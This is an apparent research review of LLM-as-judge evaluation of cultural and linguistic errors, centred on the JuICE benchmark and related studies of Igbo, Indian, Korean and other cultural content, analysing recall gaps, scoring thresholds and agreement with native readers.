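Random labelling mistakes make categories look more alike. Suppose a judge finds 60% of inaccuracies and 30% of connotation errors, but a fifth of the errors under each label belong under the other. Its measured recall would be 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54% for inaccuracies and 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36% for connotation errors, so a real gap of 30 points would shrink to 18. Random mislabelling therefore cannot explain a large measured gap between thin and thick errors, and the real gap would tend to be larger.

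Mistakes that follow a pattern are more worrying. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that estimates based on a model's labels are unbiased only if the labelling errors average zero across all the groups being compared. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which is about guessing people's demographic group from their names, adds that the direction of the bias depends on the pattern of errors, which an accuracy figure does not measure. Kappa does not measure it either.

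Gemini sorted each error partly by its explanation, so it may have been more likely to label an error an inaccuracy when the explanation cited a definite fact. Errors that contradict a definite fact are also likely to be the easiest for a judge to find. If so, the sorting would put easy errors in the thin group and make the gap look larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the judges that the team tested, so the errors it handled best when sorting may be the ones it found most easily when judging. This second concern applies much less to judges from other companies.

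Some of the border cases would have the opposite effect, making the measured gap look smaller than the real gap between checkable and interpretive errors. A judge that has learned the official list of religions gets credit for catching a thick error without much interpretation, and a judge that misses the shouting bus driver loses credit for a thin one. The published examples don't show which effect is larger.

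Grouping the categories into thin and thick removes some of the ambiguity. The soda example, for instance, is thick whether it is classed as missingness or incoherence. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models, shows how much merging can help. When two annotators sorted the rationales in models' answers into five classes, kappa was 0.37 in a deliberately difficult sample and 0.60 in a broader one. After the researchers merged the classes into two and dropped the abstentions, kappa rose to 0.60 and 0.79, respectively. Agreement on *JuICE* would probably rise too, though perhaps by less, because the religions, the modest dress, the bus driver and "hwangap 60" all sit on the border between thin and thick. Small differences between two thick categories, such as specificity and connotation, deserve little weight.

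The team could test how much the labels affect the results. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), which measures mistakes in references that AI systems write, also used a model to label its results. That model agreed with a human only somewhat better, with a kappa of 0.67. When the researchers replaced the model's labels with the human's on a sample of 521 items, overall accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the disagreements hardly affected that result. The 191 human-labeled errors in *JuICE* would allow a similar check of the comparison between thin and thick errors, but they are too few to check individual classes, which average about 24 errors each.

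A larger human-labelled sample could also be used to correct the figures. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes several methods, including one that needs a large, representative and trustworthy sample. Trustworthiness would be the difficult requirement here, because with a kappa of 0.59 between humans, one person's label is not a safe standard. Several people would have to discuss each borderline case and agree on a rule for similar cases.

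## What judges find and miss in long answers: the JuICE experiment

Bhagat and colleagues had collected about 2,900 marked errors, but only in stories about India. *JuICE* covers four countries and other kinds of writing as well. It came out in May 2026, and a revised version followed in November. In the revised version, the best judge has an F1 of 0.51, and no judge finds more than 48% of the errors that native readers found. These figures were 0.52 and 50% in the May version because it used a slightly looser rule for matching a judge's flags to the known errors.

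### How the team built the answer key

The answers are about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The team collected answers in English for all four countries and also in the main local language for the three Asian countries, which makes seven settings.

In each setting, language models wrote stories, proposed ideas and gave practical advice. The team adapted 20 story prompts and 20 idea prompts from the questions in *BLEnD* and used the same ones for every country. They also took ten advice prompts for each setting from *CultureBank*, except for Bangladesh, which had only five suitable prompts, so each model answered those twice. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 235B) wrote answers of up to 400 words each, producing 150 answers per setting and 1,050 in total.

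The open model gpt-oss-120b did the proofreading mentioned in the previous section, which removed the thin errors that a language model finds most easily. In unedited text, judges would probably catch a larger share of the thin errors, making the gap between thin and thick errors look wider.

The team recruited 44 native readers and assigned two to each answer. The readers marked each error, explained it and rated how serious it was. Two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, annotated the same answers in the same format, partly to catch errors that people might overlook. Humans averaged 2.26 flags per answer, compared with about 4.9 for Gemini and 3.3 for GPT.

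Each reader then checked the other's flags, and both readers checked those from the two models. An error needed unanimous approval to stay in the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro then merged flags that pointed to the same problem. The team reviewed 50 of the pairs the model had compared and found no mistakes. This left 7,470 errors in 33,621 sentences, or about seven per answer.

### When a flag counts as a match

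A judge rarely marks exactly the same words as the answer key, so the team needed a rule for partial overlaps. The rule uses intersection over union, the number of words that two spans share divided by the number of words they cover together. A flag counts as a match if the result is above 0.2. For example, suppose an error is six words long and the judge flags four words, two of which are part of the error. Together the spans cover eight words, and 2 / 8 = 0.25, so the flag matches. If they shared only one word, the result would be 1 / 9 = 0.11, and the flag would not match.

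The rule rejects flags that are much longer than the error, even if the judge's explanation is right. In the story about the Seoul sports bar, the marked error is one word, "soda". A judge that flags a five-word phrase containing "soda" scores 1 / 5 = 0.2, which is not above the threshold. The May version's threshold was 0.15, so a phrase of up to six words would have matched.

The team set the 0.2 threshold using another model, Gemma 4 31B. Gemma was given pairs of flags and known errors, with their explanations, and classified whether both concerned the same problem. For each judge, the team looked for the threshold that best reproduced Gemma's decisions, then took the median. At 0.2, the word-overlap rule had an average F1 of 0.79 against Gemma's decisions. This is good enough for comparing judges, but the rule still credits some flags that overlap an error by accident and rejects some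 that identify it correctly.

A simpler rule would count any overlap as a match. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) tested this rule in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* by stretching, in both directions, the error spans that four language models had marked in translations. The stretched spans located the errors less precisely but scored higher, because longer spans are more likely to overlap with a reference span. Intersection over union mostly avoids this problem because it divides the overlap by the total number of words covered, which a longer flag also increases. The choice of rule matters here because Ochieng and colleagues found that judges tend to mark longer passages than people do.

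Even a good overlap doesn't show that the judge understood the error. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), GPT-5.4 reviewed AI translations of four Soviet films and flagged something in 73% to 91% of the culturally loaded passages, depending on the film. But when a smaller model compared those complaints with approved analyses of the passages, only 9% to 16% concerned the actual difficulty. Of the rest, some addressed a different aspect of the passage, and others objected to translations nearly identical to the approved one. The problem is probably much smaller in *JuICE*, where the team chose the threshold by comparing explanations. Still, its recall figures measure whether a judge marked roughly the right words, so some credited flags will have the wrong reason.

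### How the judges scored

The table gives the results for ten judges at the May version's threshold of 0.15. At 0.2, the scores are a little lower (0.43 instead of 0.45 for Gemma 4 31B, for example) and the judges' order is much the same. The last column is recall divided by precision, which is roughly the number of flags a judge raised for each known error.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flags per known error |
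|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
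| Llama 4 Scout | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 1.9 |

All ten models were available by early May 2026. The November revision adds four models specialised in Asian languages (discussed in a later section) but no newer general-purpose models. The results therefore cover Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and their contemporaries, and later models may do better. Within the Gemma 4 family, F1 at the 0.2 threshold rises with model size, from 0.08 to 0.25 to 0.43. Size made much less difference for Qwen3, whose 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.26 and whose 30-billion-parameter model scored 0.28.

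People marking errors independently don't get close to an F1 of 1 either, so 0.51 may be less poor than it sounds. Perrella and colleagues took translations that three people had annotated separately and scored two of the annotations against the third. The human F1 was between 0.28 and 0.44, depending on the test set, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 0.26 and 0.40. Their measure gives only partial credit for partial overlap, so these scores run lower than those in *JuICE*. In stories for African communities, Ochieng and colleagues found an F1 of 0.42 between people, and 0.22 between a model judge and people when partly overlapping spans counted. The *JuICE* team did not publish a comparable score for native readers, so it's unclear how far the best judges are from what a careful person would achieve.

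### Cautious judges and weak ones

A judge can have low recall because it doesn't detect the errors or because it reports only those it detects with high confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 finds only 37% of the known errors, but it also raises few flags, and more than half of them match known errors. GPT-5.4 mini raises slightly fewer flags than Opus, and a smaller share of them match. Its recall is also lower than Opus's, so caution alone can't explain how many errors it misses.

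Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher precision and higher recall than Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 30B, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 4 Scout, so it is the better judge however one weighs the two measures. It is not clearly better than Opus, because it finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. Gemini has the higher F1 score only because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. To learn which model recognises more errors, the team would have to make Opus less cautious, for instance by asking it to report anything that might be wrong, and then compare the two models when they raise the same number of flags.

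Some of the gap between thin and thick errors might also arise because judges report only the errors they detect with high confidence. A misspelt word is clearly wrong, while an unusual drink in a sports bar is more a matter of opinion, so a judge could detect both and report only the first. This would lower its recall for thick errors, and the basic experiment can't distinguish it from a failure to detect them. Prompts that describe the thick categories raise recall and lower precision, as a later section explains, which would be consistent with judges leaving out errors they had detected.

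### Judging one sentence at a time

The team also ran a simpler test, in which the judge gets a sentence with its prompt and the full answer and marks whether the sentence contains a cultural or linguistic error. This test doesn't depend on where a span begins or ends.

Gemini 3.1 Pro again did best, with an F1 of 0.57, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 0.52 and GPT-5.5 with 0.50. Opus was even more cautious here. Of the sentences it flagged, 77% were wrong according to the answer key, but it found only 24% of all the faulty sentences.

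Most judges had an accuracy of 78% to 85%, with Opus at 85%, but this is weak evidence that they can detect errors. The published scores imply that about 18% of the sentences contain a known error, so a judge that called every sentence clean would be right about 82% of the time.

F1 also needs a baseline. A judge that flagged every sentence as wrong would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.18, for an F1 of 0.31. GPT-5.4 mini (0.21) and Llama 4 Scout (0.17) scored below that, and Opus was only slightly higher (0.37). Opus is still more useful than a judge that flags everything, because the errors it flags are usually real. Precision is the better guide for a developer who wants a short list of likely errors to fix. F1 is more useful when missing an error is about as bad as raising a false alarm.

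### Which errors the judges missed

The revised paper reports recall by category for the six judges with the highest F1. Each range below runs from the lowest recall among the six to the highest.

| Category | Kind | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | thin | 0.36 to 0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy | thin | 0.38 to 0.69 |
| Cultural connotation error | thick | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| Cultural specificity error | thick | 0.28 to 0.47 |
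| Cultural missingness | thick | 0.19 to 0.31 |

Judges did worst on missingness, where an answer leaves out essential context. Even the best of the six found fewer than a third of these cases. The sentence test shows a similar pattern, with recall of 0.31 to 0.65 for explicit linguistic errors, 0.25 to 0.60 for inaccuracies and 0.10 to 0.31 for missingness. So the difficulty of marking the right words doesn't fully explain the weakness.

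Even among thin errors, each of the six judges missed at least 28% of the explicit linguistic ones, and the weakest missed nearly two thirds. Some of this is due to the proofreading, but a developer who relied on a judge to catch surface mistakes in this material would still miss many.

### How large is the gap?

The revised version also compares recall for thick and thin errors within each setting, averaged over all 14 judges. Recall was lower for thick errors in all seven settings, but only by 3.1 to 9.7 percentage points, a much smaller gap than the category figures suggest. From this average alone, it is unclear how useful the distinction between thick and thin errors is for understanding judges.

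Part of the answer is that the average includes weak judges, and a judge's gap tends to shrink as its flags get closer to random guesses. A judge that flagged words at random would find thick and thin errors about equally often, so its gap would be close to zero.

The ranges in the table confirm that the gap is wider in judges that find more errors. The judge with the highest recall on explicit linguistic errors found 72% of them. No judge found more than 31% of the missingness errors, so that judge's gap between the two categories is at least 41 points. The judge with the lowest recall on explicit linguistic errors found 36% of them. Every judge found at least 19% of the missingness errors, so that judge's gap is at most 17 points. For specificity errors, the same reasoning gives a gap of at least 25 points for the first judge and at most 8 for the second.

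The judge with lower recall has a smaller gap between explicit and missingness recall, only partly because low recall leaves less room for one. The judge that found 72% of the explicit errors was less than half as likely to find a missingness error as an explicit one. The judge that found 36% of the explicit errors was at least 53% as likely. Better judges seem to be stronger mainly on surface errors and less so on missing context, but this compares different models at one point in time and doesn't show how any one company's models have changed.

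The average also combines five thick categories. Two of them, cultural incoherence and implicit linguistic errors, are not in the table above. Judges probably find these more easily than missingness, because an out-of-place ingredient or an awkward phrase appears in the text. If so, "judges miss thick errors" is too general, and the claim is strongest for missing context.

The gap in recall between thick and thin errors could also arise because thick errors are more common in settings where judges miss more errors of both kinds. Half of the errors in the American answers are thick, compared with 36% in the Bengali ones, and Gemma 4 31B finds only 20% of all the American errors but 44% of the Bengali ones. However, this effect is small. If Gemma found thick and thin errors equally often within each setting, its pooled recall for the two kinds would still differ by about one point. The mix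 of settings does not affect the gaps of 3.1 to 9.7 points, because the team measured them within settings.

Random labelling mistakes would also make the measured gap smaller than the real one, as the previous section explained. Together, the results support a real but uneven gap, which is modest for the average judge but large for missing context in the judges that developers would be most likely to choose.

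### What the two helper models did to the answer key

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 found many of the errors on the list, and closely related models took the top three places in the main test. A judge has an advantage if a similar model helped write the list it is scored against. This advantage may be larger for thin errors, because most of the errors the two models contributed were thin.

Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors found by people, 39.1% of those found by Gemini and 24.0% of those found by GPT. The team concludes that people are more sensitive to errors that require cultural interpretation. But these percentages are shares of very different totals. Gemini raised about 4.9 flags per answer, and readers accepted about nine in ten. If 39.1% of the accepted flags were thick errors, Gemini found about 1.7 thick errors per answer. The human figures imply about 1.7 accepted errors per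 answer, of which about 0.8 were thick. Even if that average is per reader, and the two readers of an answer never marked the same error, together they would have found about 1.6 thick errors, slightly fewer than Gemini.

Gemini therefore found at least about as many thick errors as the native readers did. Its share of thick errors is lower because it also found so many thin ones. The readers missed errors too, since one reader's accepted marks would make up at most about a quarter of the final list. This may be partly because a person reading hundreds of words of machine-written prose doesn't stop to mark every awkward phrase. GPT-5.1 fits the team's claim better, because it found more accepted errors per answer than a reader did but only about 0.7 thick ones.

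The shares don't show whether the models found the same thick errors as people. To check this, the team scored the judges only on errors that native readers had marked in the first stage. The highest recall on this subset was 0.48, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached at the 0.15 threshold, down from 0.57 on the full list.

The subset has a higher share of thick errors (46.5% instead of 40.5%), but that explains little of the drop. Even if Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall were 40 points lower for thick errors than for thin ones, the six-point difference would reduce its overall recall by only 2.4 points, and the actual drop is nine. Most of the rest probably comes from excluding the errors that only models had found, since other models are likely to find those too. The full list therefore makes judges look better than they are at finding what native readers notice.

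On the subset, too, recall is higher for explicit linguistic errors and inaccuracies than for the thicker cultural categories. This is the paper's best evidence that the gap is real, because no model helped find these errors. Gemini did sort them into categories and rewrite the explanations, so it still had some influence on the subset.

### Why F1 is so low on the errors people found

No judge has an F1 above 0.26 on the subset, about half the best score on the full list. Most of the drop comes from the scoring rather than from worse performance by the judges.

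On the subset of errors that people had found, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 0.48 and an F1 of 0.26 at the 0.15 threshold, which implies a precision of about 0.18. Its precision on the full list was 0.48. Out of every 100 flags it raised, about 48 matched an error on the full list, and about 18 matched one that people had found. The other 30 matched errors that a model had found first and both native readers had accepted, so they count as false alarms on the subset.

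Perrella and colleagues saw something similar in translation. They scored automatic systems against two kinds of human annotation, one of which is known to mark fewer errors. Average precision was lower against that kind (0.10 versus 0.22), while recall was slightly higher. The two sets covered different languages, which may explain part of the difference, but precision drops in any case when the human annotation marks fewer errors.

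F1 on the subset also favours judges that flag few errors, because they collect fewer of these artificial false alarms. In the May version, Gemma 4 31B had the highest F1 on the subset at 0.27, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 0.26. Gemma and Opus, both cautious judges, rose in the ranking. This could mean that the full list had favoured models related to its helper models, but Gemma is a Google model like Gemini, and caution explains the change well enough. Recall is the measure to use on this subset, and Gemini 3 Flash still ranks first on it in the May version.

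### How many false alarms are real errors?

About half the flags from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 match nothing even on the full list. Some of these flags are certainly wrong. But native readers agreed with 84% to 93% of the flags that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 raised during construction, depending on the model and setting. Since readers accepted about nine in ten flags from GPT-5.1, it would be surprising if more than half of those from the newer GPT-5.5 were wrong.

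More likely, many of the unmatched flags are real errors that nobody had marked. The team says the list is conservative and not meant to be exhaustive, and a new judge loses precision whenever it flags a real error that both readers and both helper models missed.

However, the acceptance rates probably overstate how many unmatched flags are real. A model's flag entered the data only if both readers agreed, so the share that entered may be lower than the average rate of agreement. The newer judges also seem to flag more. GPT-5.1 raised about 3.3 flags per answer, while GPT-5.5's scores imply between seven and eight, and the extra flags are likely to be less clear-cut. Some flags also fail to match only because they cover too many words.

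The readers may also have been lenient. In every setting, they accepted the models' flags more often than each other's, which they accepted only 64% to 87% of the time. This could be because the models mostly flagged thin errors, which are easier to agree on. The fluent explanation a model attaches to each flag may also have persuaded readers who hadn't noticed anything wrong. The published figures don't separate these two possible causes.

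The team could test whether the newer judges' unmatched flags identify real errors by showing fresh readers a sample of them, mixed with invented flags that have equally fluent explanations. If readers accepted most of the judges' flags and rejected the invented ones, the judges' precision would be much higher than 0.5. Until then, the precision figures are best treated as lower limits, although flags that match by accident could inflate them.

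The same check would help with thick errors in particular. Every known error has a category label, so the team can report recall by category, but a flag that matches no known error has no label. We therefore don't know whether the judges' apparent false alarms are mostly about grammar and facts or include cultural objections that these readers did not share or did not think of.

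## Finding an error compared with scoring an answer

In *JuICE*, the judge must find whatever is wrong with an answer, and the best judge reached an F1 of 0.51. Many other studies set an easier task, and some report that judges agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. Both results can be right because the tasks differ.

In the Indonesian story, the scent of jasmine brings peace. If a researcher asks a judge to find any errors, the judge has to pick out the jasmine from several hundred words and identify it as an error without help.

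If the researcher asks for a score from 0 to 2 for cultural accuracy, the request at least specifies which quality to assess. Scoring still requires knowledge of what is accurate, and the judge must also determine how many points to deduct for a mistake.

The researcher could instead tell the judge the norm, that a sudden smell of jasmine suggests a spirit is present, and ask whether the story is consistent with it. The judge then needs almost no knowledge of Java, because it only has to compare two pieces of text.

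### Scoring answers about Igbo culture

The clearest failure at scoring comes from CAB-Igbo, the benchmark in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*. Its 296 questions cover family, food, festivals, funerals, proverbs and etiquette. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five parts. The team posed every question in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and models answered the open-ended form in two to four sentences.

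A native-speaking linguist scored the open answers to 59 of the questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored them as an automated judge. The team excluded Gemini's own answers so that it would not grade itself, leaving 1,238 answers with both scores. The table uses weighted kappa, which penalises a two-point disagreement more than a one-point one.

| Criterion (0 to 2 points) | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Linguist's mean | Judge's mean |
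|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | 0.833 | 90.9% | 1.494 | 1.580 |
| Pragmatic proficiency (fit to the situation) | 0.261 | 22.1% | 0.767 | 1.560 |
| Epistemic fidelity (accuracy about Igbo culture) | 0.112 | 59.8% | 0.054 | 0.574 |
| Representational richness (cultural depth) | 0.100 | 59.9% | 0.054 | 0.510 |

The kappa for fidelity is very low, but it would probably have been low in any case because the linguist gave almost every answer zero. A mean of 0.054 over 1,238 answers is about 67 points in total, so at least 94% of the answers scored zero. When one rater's scores hardly vary, chance agreement is high relative to actual agreement, and a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero.

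The other figures don't have this problem, and they still look bad for the judge. The two raters disagreed on about 40% of the answers. The linguist gave points to at most 5%, so at least a third of all the answers got points from the judge and zero from the linguist. By the same reasoning, nearly one in ten got full marks from the judge and zero from the linguist.

The kappa of 0.833 for linguistic quality is probably inflated. Several models broke down when asked questions in Igbo, and one answer consists almost entirely of the word *agha*, repeated more than 160 times. Even a judge who knows very little Igbo could give that answer a zero. Agreement would probably have been lower if the team had counted only readable answers.

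The result for pragmatic proficiency is also hard to interpret. The judge's scores were much too high, but their rank correlation with the linguist's was 0.883. That correlation may mostly reflect fluency, which the linguistic quality scores already measure, rather than the judge's ability to tell which answers suited the situation better. For each of the seven models, the linguist's average for pragmatic proficiency is almost exactly half the average for linguistic quality, which suggests that the linguist gave one point to nearly every fluent answer and none to broken ones.

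The linguist also gave each answer the same score for fidelity as for richness. The team argues that detail built on a false premise isn't depth. This is reasonable, but it means the table's four rows contain less independent evidence about culture than they appear to.

### Was the judge lenient or the linguist severe?

With only one human rater, it's hard to tell how much of the gap between human and automated scores comes from that rater's strictness. The guidelines told the linguist to choose the lower score when in doubt, which would lower the human averages somewhat. The team acknowledges the problem and plans to have two people score 100 to 200 answers. A second linguist might well give more partial credit, but it would take a lot more to close a tenfold gap in fidelity.

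Another, simpler explanation for the judge's scores is that Gemini 2.0 Flash lacked the knowledge to answer the questions. When it answered the same questions, the linguist rated only 26.0% of its explanations fully correct. A judge is unlikely to catch a mistake that it would also make. The paper doesn't include the judge's prompt, so it is unclear whether the judge was given the correct answers. If it was, its lenient scoring is much harder to explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also several generations old, and a newer model may be more accurate about Igbo culture.

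The multiple-choice results suggest that including a correct answer in the prompt would help an automated judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini were both far better at recognising the right answer than at producing it. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option for 97.2% of the items on the 59 questions. The gap was wider for GPT-4o mini, which chose correctly on 87.0% of the items but gave a fully correct explanation for only 2.3%.

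Some of this gap comes from the multiple-choice format. A model that guesses gets a quarter of the items right, and some of the wrong options are easy to rule out. For a proverb about sharing first with the extended family, one wrong option has people dividing everything into strictly equal portions for "absolute egalitarianism". A model could reject that without knowing the proverb. The standard for a fully correct explanation was also strict, and the same linguist applied it throughout.

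Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in the same direction in *The Culture Within*. They tested three open models on 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present. Given only the country, the models chose the locally documented behaviour 76% to 87% of the time, but recommended it in their own words only 58% to 75% of the time. The gap therefore isn't limited to Igbo or to one linguist, although its size depends heavily on the questions and the marking.

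### Other judges that scored without a standard

Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) also found in *DIWALI* that automated judges gave higher scores than people did. The researchers had seven small models adapt American maths problems for Indian readers. One model changed a problem about Billy selling DVDs on a Tuesday to one about Rohan selling CDs on Diwali. This replaces the name and the day, but selling CDs has nothing to do with how anyone celebrates Diwali.

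Five people from different parts of India rated 50 adaptations by each model for cultural relevance, on a scale from 0 to 5. Their averages for the models ranged from 0.75 to 2.68. A Llama judge's averages ranged from 2.71 to 3.56, while a Mistral judge gave every model nearly the same average, between 3.17 and 3.35. The model that people rated lowest, at 0.75, got 3.21 from the Mistral judge.

A judge that scores too generously can still be useful for comparing models if it ranks them correctly, but these two did only slightly better than chance. The Llama judge ordered 13 of the 21 pairs of models as people did, and the Mistral judge 12 (Kendall's tau of 0.24 and 0.14). Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and the five people did not agree closely with each other, with kappas between 0.21 and 0.59 depending on the model. Both judges were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters,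 so these results are weak evidence about the judges that developers would choose today.

Automated judges can also give lower scores than human raters. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared scores from native speakers and GPT-5.2 on 100 language-tutoring answers in ten African languages, and the native speakers scored the answers higher on most criteria. The paper suggests that the judge underestimated the answers, but no third party checked either set of scores, so the native speakers could equally have been lenient. The two sets of scores were closest on coherence and naturalness, much as the Igbo linguist's and Gemini's were closest on linguistic quality.

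The right correction for this problem would differ between judges and materials, so subtracting a fixed amount from a judge's scores would be a mistake. Researchers would need human scores to work out the correction.

### Checking answers against a stated norm

Judges do best in studies that give them the relevant norm. Vo and Koyejo used GPT-5 to rate ten models' explanations, each on one of four qualities. To validate these ratings, three trained annotators independently rated 400 of the answers.

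The Pearson correlation between the judge's ratings and the annotators' ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 across the four qualities. It was highest for connotation, which was also where the annotators agreed most with each other. For simple correctness, kappa was 0.79 between the judge and people, and 0.82 between people.

This seems to contradict *JuICE*, where even the best of the leading judges found only 55% of connotation errors, but GPT-5 had a much easier task. For connotation, its prompt named the symbol, and it only had to decide whether the answer interpreted that symbol correctly. The models under test had been told to explain any symbols, so the relevant passage was usually easy to find. For the other qualities, the prompt gave GPT-5 the norm itself. In the *JuICE* story, the judge has to recognize without being told that jasmine is a symbol.

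The correlations also don't show whether a judge's ratings are too high or too low overall. Pearson correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a judge that always rated answers 0.2 too high would still have a correlation of 1. The leniency found in the Igbo study might not show up here, though the kappa for correctness makes a large bias on that measure unlikely.

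The judge and the annotators disagreed strongly about 78 of the 400 answers. Of these disagreements, 38% involved fine distinctions between groups within a country and 32% involved conflicting norms whose order of priority was only implicit. Even with the norm available, somebody still has to decide how it applies in such cases, so the judge did worst where checking an answer required the most interpretation.

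Arif and colleagues tested their judges in a similar way, giving Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B each answer along with the country and the documented norm, for example that people in Indonesia don't open presents as soon as they receive them. The judges then labelled the answer aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Three annotators labelled the answers using the same information.

The Gemma judge's agreement with the annotators on whether an answer was aligned had a kappa of 0.72, and the Qwen judge's had a kappa of 0.73. The judges were stricter, labeling about 49% of the answers aligned, compared with 59% for the annotators. Neither judge gave that label to an answer that an annotator considered misaligned. The sample had only 105 annotations of 65 answers, so the true kappa could be noticeably higher or lower.

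The two judges agreed with each other more than with people, with a kappa of 0.88 between them over the full set of answers. A developer who used the second judge to check the first would be too confident, because the two are strict in some of the same ways.

Both studies also use a different human standard from *JuICE*. Three annotators can't know dozens of countries as natives do, so they too had to rely on the norms they were given. Their agreement with the judge shows that both understood the norm and the answer in much the same way, but not that an Indonesian would find the answer natural. For example, an answer could correctly tell the host to put the present aside and then suggest opening a bottle of wine for guests who are observant Muslims. If the norm concerned only presents, nothing in it would lead the judge to lower the score.

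A fixed standard can also exclude answers that local people would accept. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested judges on answers to riddles from many communities. Individual judges agreed with people on whether an answer was correct at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the agreement between people. But they rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people considered valid but different from the usual one, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. Such answers are a minority, so the overall kappa hardly reflects this weakness.

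### How much does the task explain?

Comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of the task, because they also differ in their judges, cultures and human raters. The best evidence comes from an older experiment that changed the task while keeping the models and errors the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) introduced KUDGE, a Korean test of automated judges. For one part, a Korean annotator deliberately added errors to answers that people had rated highly. A corrupted answer was kept only if three reviewers recognised its error, which left 54.

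When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the 54 corrupted answers one at a time, each mentioned the error in only 9. Of the 34 errors that changed as little as a single word, GPT-4o mentioned one and Claude none. Both did better when the error ran through a whole paragraph.

The researchers then showed the models each corrupted answer next to the original and asked which was better. GPT-4o identified 26 of the errors and Claude 32, about three times as many as before. The errors were the same, so the models must have been able to recognise many that they hadn't mentioned when scoring. GPT-4o still made up false reasons for its choice in 13 cases, and Claude did so in 16.

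The paper describes the errors as cultural misrepresentations or false information, but the examples it prints are mostly thin. One says Japanese colonial rule in Korea began in 1110 instead of 1910. Another swaps Korean and French gardens throughout, so it describes French gardens as avoiding symmetry. KUDGE therefore supports the broader claim that a judge that only has to give a score can miss thin errors, even a wrong date, as well as thick ones.

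There are two reasons to be cautious about the threefold increase. The original differed from the corrupted answer only at the error, which makes the comparison much easier than checking an answer against a general norm. The scoring prompt in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* also contained instructions to assess the answer strictly by a given rubric, but not to list errors, so the models may have detected some errors without reporting them. Both models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably catch more of the wrong dates.

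That scoring prompt also contained a model answer worth full marks, which evidently didn't help much. A model answer to the same question may never mention the detail that somebody has changed. This suggests that extra material helps a judge mainly when it bears directly on the error. In work that isn't about culture, *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found only a modest benefit from giving judges a reference answer. One method reached 77.7% accuracy with a reference, compared with 72.3% for a standard prompt without one.

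More recently, Gemma 4 31B served as a judge in both *JuICE* and *The Culture Within*. It found only about a third of the known errors in *JuICE*, but agreed well with people in *The Culture Within*, where Arif and colleagues gave it the norm. The model was the same, so it can't explain the difference, but the material might explain part of it. The *JuICE* answers were long and contained several errors each, whereas *The Culture Within* asked one question about one norm.

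The evidence suggests that judges do well when someone has already identified the relevant piece of culture, and much worse when they have to identify it themselves. This would explain why the film-translation judge in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* so often flagged something other than the real difficulty.

### Results that the task doesn't explain

Some results don't fit. In *CCBENCH*, the judge had a checklist for every user, so it should only have had to check answers against a list, but it still agreed with people less often than they agreed with each other. Even the people often disagreed, so the items may have been hard for anyone to apply. The judge had also generated the checklists itself, and a model-generated norm may be less clear than one from a published guide.

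A judge may also fail to apply the norm it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges altered reference answers to factual questions and found that they often failed to follow a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. The altered references were false, so ignoring them might sometimes be an advantage in ordinary use. But a judge can also reject a true local custom because it has learned a different one. Checking would then be least reliable for the customs that differ most from what the judge has learned, which are the ones for which a developer most needs it.

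How closely judges match human readers also depends on the culture, even when the task and the judges stay the same. On the African health stories collected by Ochieng and colleagues, the judges' scores correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.8 with those of Hausa readers but only about 0.3 with those of amaXhosa readers. The amaXhosa readers agreed moderately with one another, so they did have a shared view for the judges to match. No judge's correlation with them remained statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests. Validating a judge on the Hausa stories would have given a developer good reason to trust it, but using it on the amaXhosa stories would have been a mistake.

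## True facts used in the wrong way

A judge can check an answer against a norm it knows, but an answer can contain only true statements about a culture and still be wrong. *JuICE* gives the example of *han*, a Korean word for a collective feeling of grief and sorrow. One answer defined the word correctly but, in describing Korean funerals, presented it as a word for mourning the dead. Korean readers marked the passage as wrong because *han* is a much broader feeling rooted in the country's history.

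In the other example, an answer said that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. An automated check accepted this because it fit a documented norm that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. Korean readers objected that black garlic does not belong in these desserts.

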